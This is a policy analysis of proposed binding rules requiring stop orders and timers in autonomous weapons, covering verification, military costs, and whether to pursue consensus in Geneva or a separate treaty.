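If weapons fail to stop 5% of the time, the chance that all 60 weapons in a test will stop is a little under 5%. An inspector who sees all 60 stop can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Testing a self-destruct mechanism would also destroy the weapons tested.

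The 1996 mines protocol already sets standards of this kind. It requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail at most 1% of the time to meet this limit. The protocol shows that states can agree on a binding failure rate and let engineers decide how to achieve it, which partly answers Russia's argument that states should choose the methods. But a 30-day limit suits a mine far better than a drone that searches for half an hour.

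A range test cannot show that an operator will stop an attack in time during a war. An inspector could measure how quickly the drone receives an order and turns away, but that took only 4 of the 17 seconds in the school-bus example. The other 13 depended on the operator, and an enemy could jam the signal and stop the order from arriving.

Software is also hard to inspect because an army can change it after the inspector leaves. Turkey said that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers would probably object too. An inspector could instead record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. Comparing fingerprints later would show whether the software had changed without revealing the code. But an army could cheat by making the weapon report the old fingerprint while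 it runs new software. Even for an honest army, weekly software updates would require up to 52 new checks a year for each type of weapon.

Of the two options joined by "and/or", a timer on a separate circuit is easier to verify. If it cuts power to the detonator after a fixed period, a software update cannot extend that period, and an inspector can seal the circuit and later check it for tampering. However, the timer does not let a person stop a mistaken attack.

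Even without inspectors, Russia and Ukraine already take apart each other's drones, and the wreckage can show whether a drone had a receiver or a timer. This evidence is incomplete because explosions destroy many parts, and each side has a motive to accuse the other. States also banned blinding lasers without an inspection system. A stop rule could still influence what armies order and what their lawyers approve. Cheating would be easier than with blinding lasers, though, because a laser needs special hardware, while a few lines of code could disable a stop function.

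A binding rule would also help people who seek redress after a strike. Showing that a recovered weapon lacked a required timer would be much simpler than proving that an army failed to take feasible precautions. If the weapon had the timer but its software failed to carry out a stop order, they would still need the weapon's records.

### What a stop function costs an army

How much a binding rule would limit armies depends heavily on its wording. If the rule required that operators be able to stop a weapon until impact, armies would have to give up the attacks that terminal guidance can now complete under jamming. A rule against choosing new targets after losing contact would let a drone finish its attack if the operator had already marked the target. It would mainly restrict weapons sent to search where no link can reach them, such as a radar-hunting munition far behind enemy lines.

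A stop channel also needs equipment and protection against forged orders. A weapon can receive a stop order without transmitting, so the channel need not reveal the weapon's position. But the operator usually needs video from the weapon to know when to send the order, and that signal can help an enemy locate the weapon. Radio hardly works under water, so a general rule would need either an exception for torpedoes or an alternative such as a timer.

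Bangladesh told the Geneva group that arms control is "rarely an act of goodwill", and that states limit weapons when this serves their security. A stop function can serve its owner by saving a friendly unit that has moved into the search area. It also lets a government recall weapons when a ceasefire begins, so that an attack launched an hour earlier does not break it. These benefits give armies a reason to install stop functions without a treaty. But a commander still has little reason to give up a successful strike to protect enemy civilians, so the case for a binding rule is stronger there.

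A rival that ignored the rule would have an advantage in long searches under jamming. The advantage would be smaller against fixed targets, which a weapon can hit if given their coordinates, and in attacks where an operator can mark the target before losing contact. Opponents of binding rules therefore have a good military argument against requiring a continuous link, but a weaker one against requiring a timer.

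### Consensus or a treaty made elsewhere

Singapore made the best case for staying with consensus. It told the September preparatory meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. South Africa wants to negotiate a treaty, but it warned against moving the talks elsewhere because rival forums could deepen divisions. A modest rule might protect more people than a strict one if Russia, China and the United States would obey only the modest one.

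That argument assumes that consensus can produce a useful rule. In September the text lost its limits on mission changes and its provision on reviewing modified weapons because every state had to agree. The states with the most to lose from a stop rule can keep removing parts of it and then present the remaining agreement as a success.

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. In September, Human Rights Watch cited a count by Stop Killer Robots of 70 parties in favour of negotiations, more than half of the 128. A majority could therefore force negotiations to begin, but adopting a protocol would probably still require consensus, so any party could block it.

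States could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for this. A group of willing states could write "shall" instead of "should", require both a stop order and a timer wherever a link is possible, and cover weapons acting on old approvals.

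Such a treaty could influence some states that refused to sign. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to member states would have to offer compliant weapons, and might find it cheaper to build one version for everyone. Members could also refuse to let allies use their territory to launch weapons that lack stop functions. The ban on cluster munitions shows the limits of this influence. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined it, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war.

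Supporters of a binding rule also have to decide when to leave the Geneva talks. If they start a separate treaty now, Russia and the United States could use it as a reason to abandon the Geneva text. If they wait until the end of 2028, armies will have had two more years to buy weapons without stop functions, and will have more to lose by accepting a ban. Governments that want the rule could reduce the harm of waiting by requiring a stop order and a timer in the weapons they buy while the talks continue.
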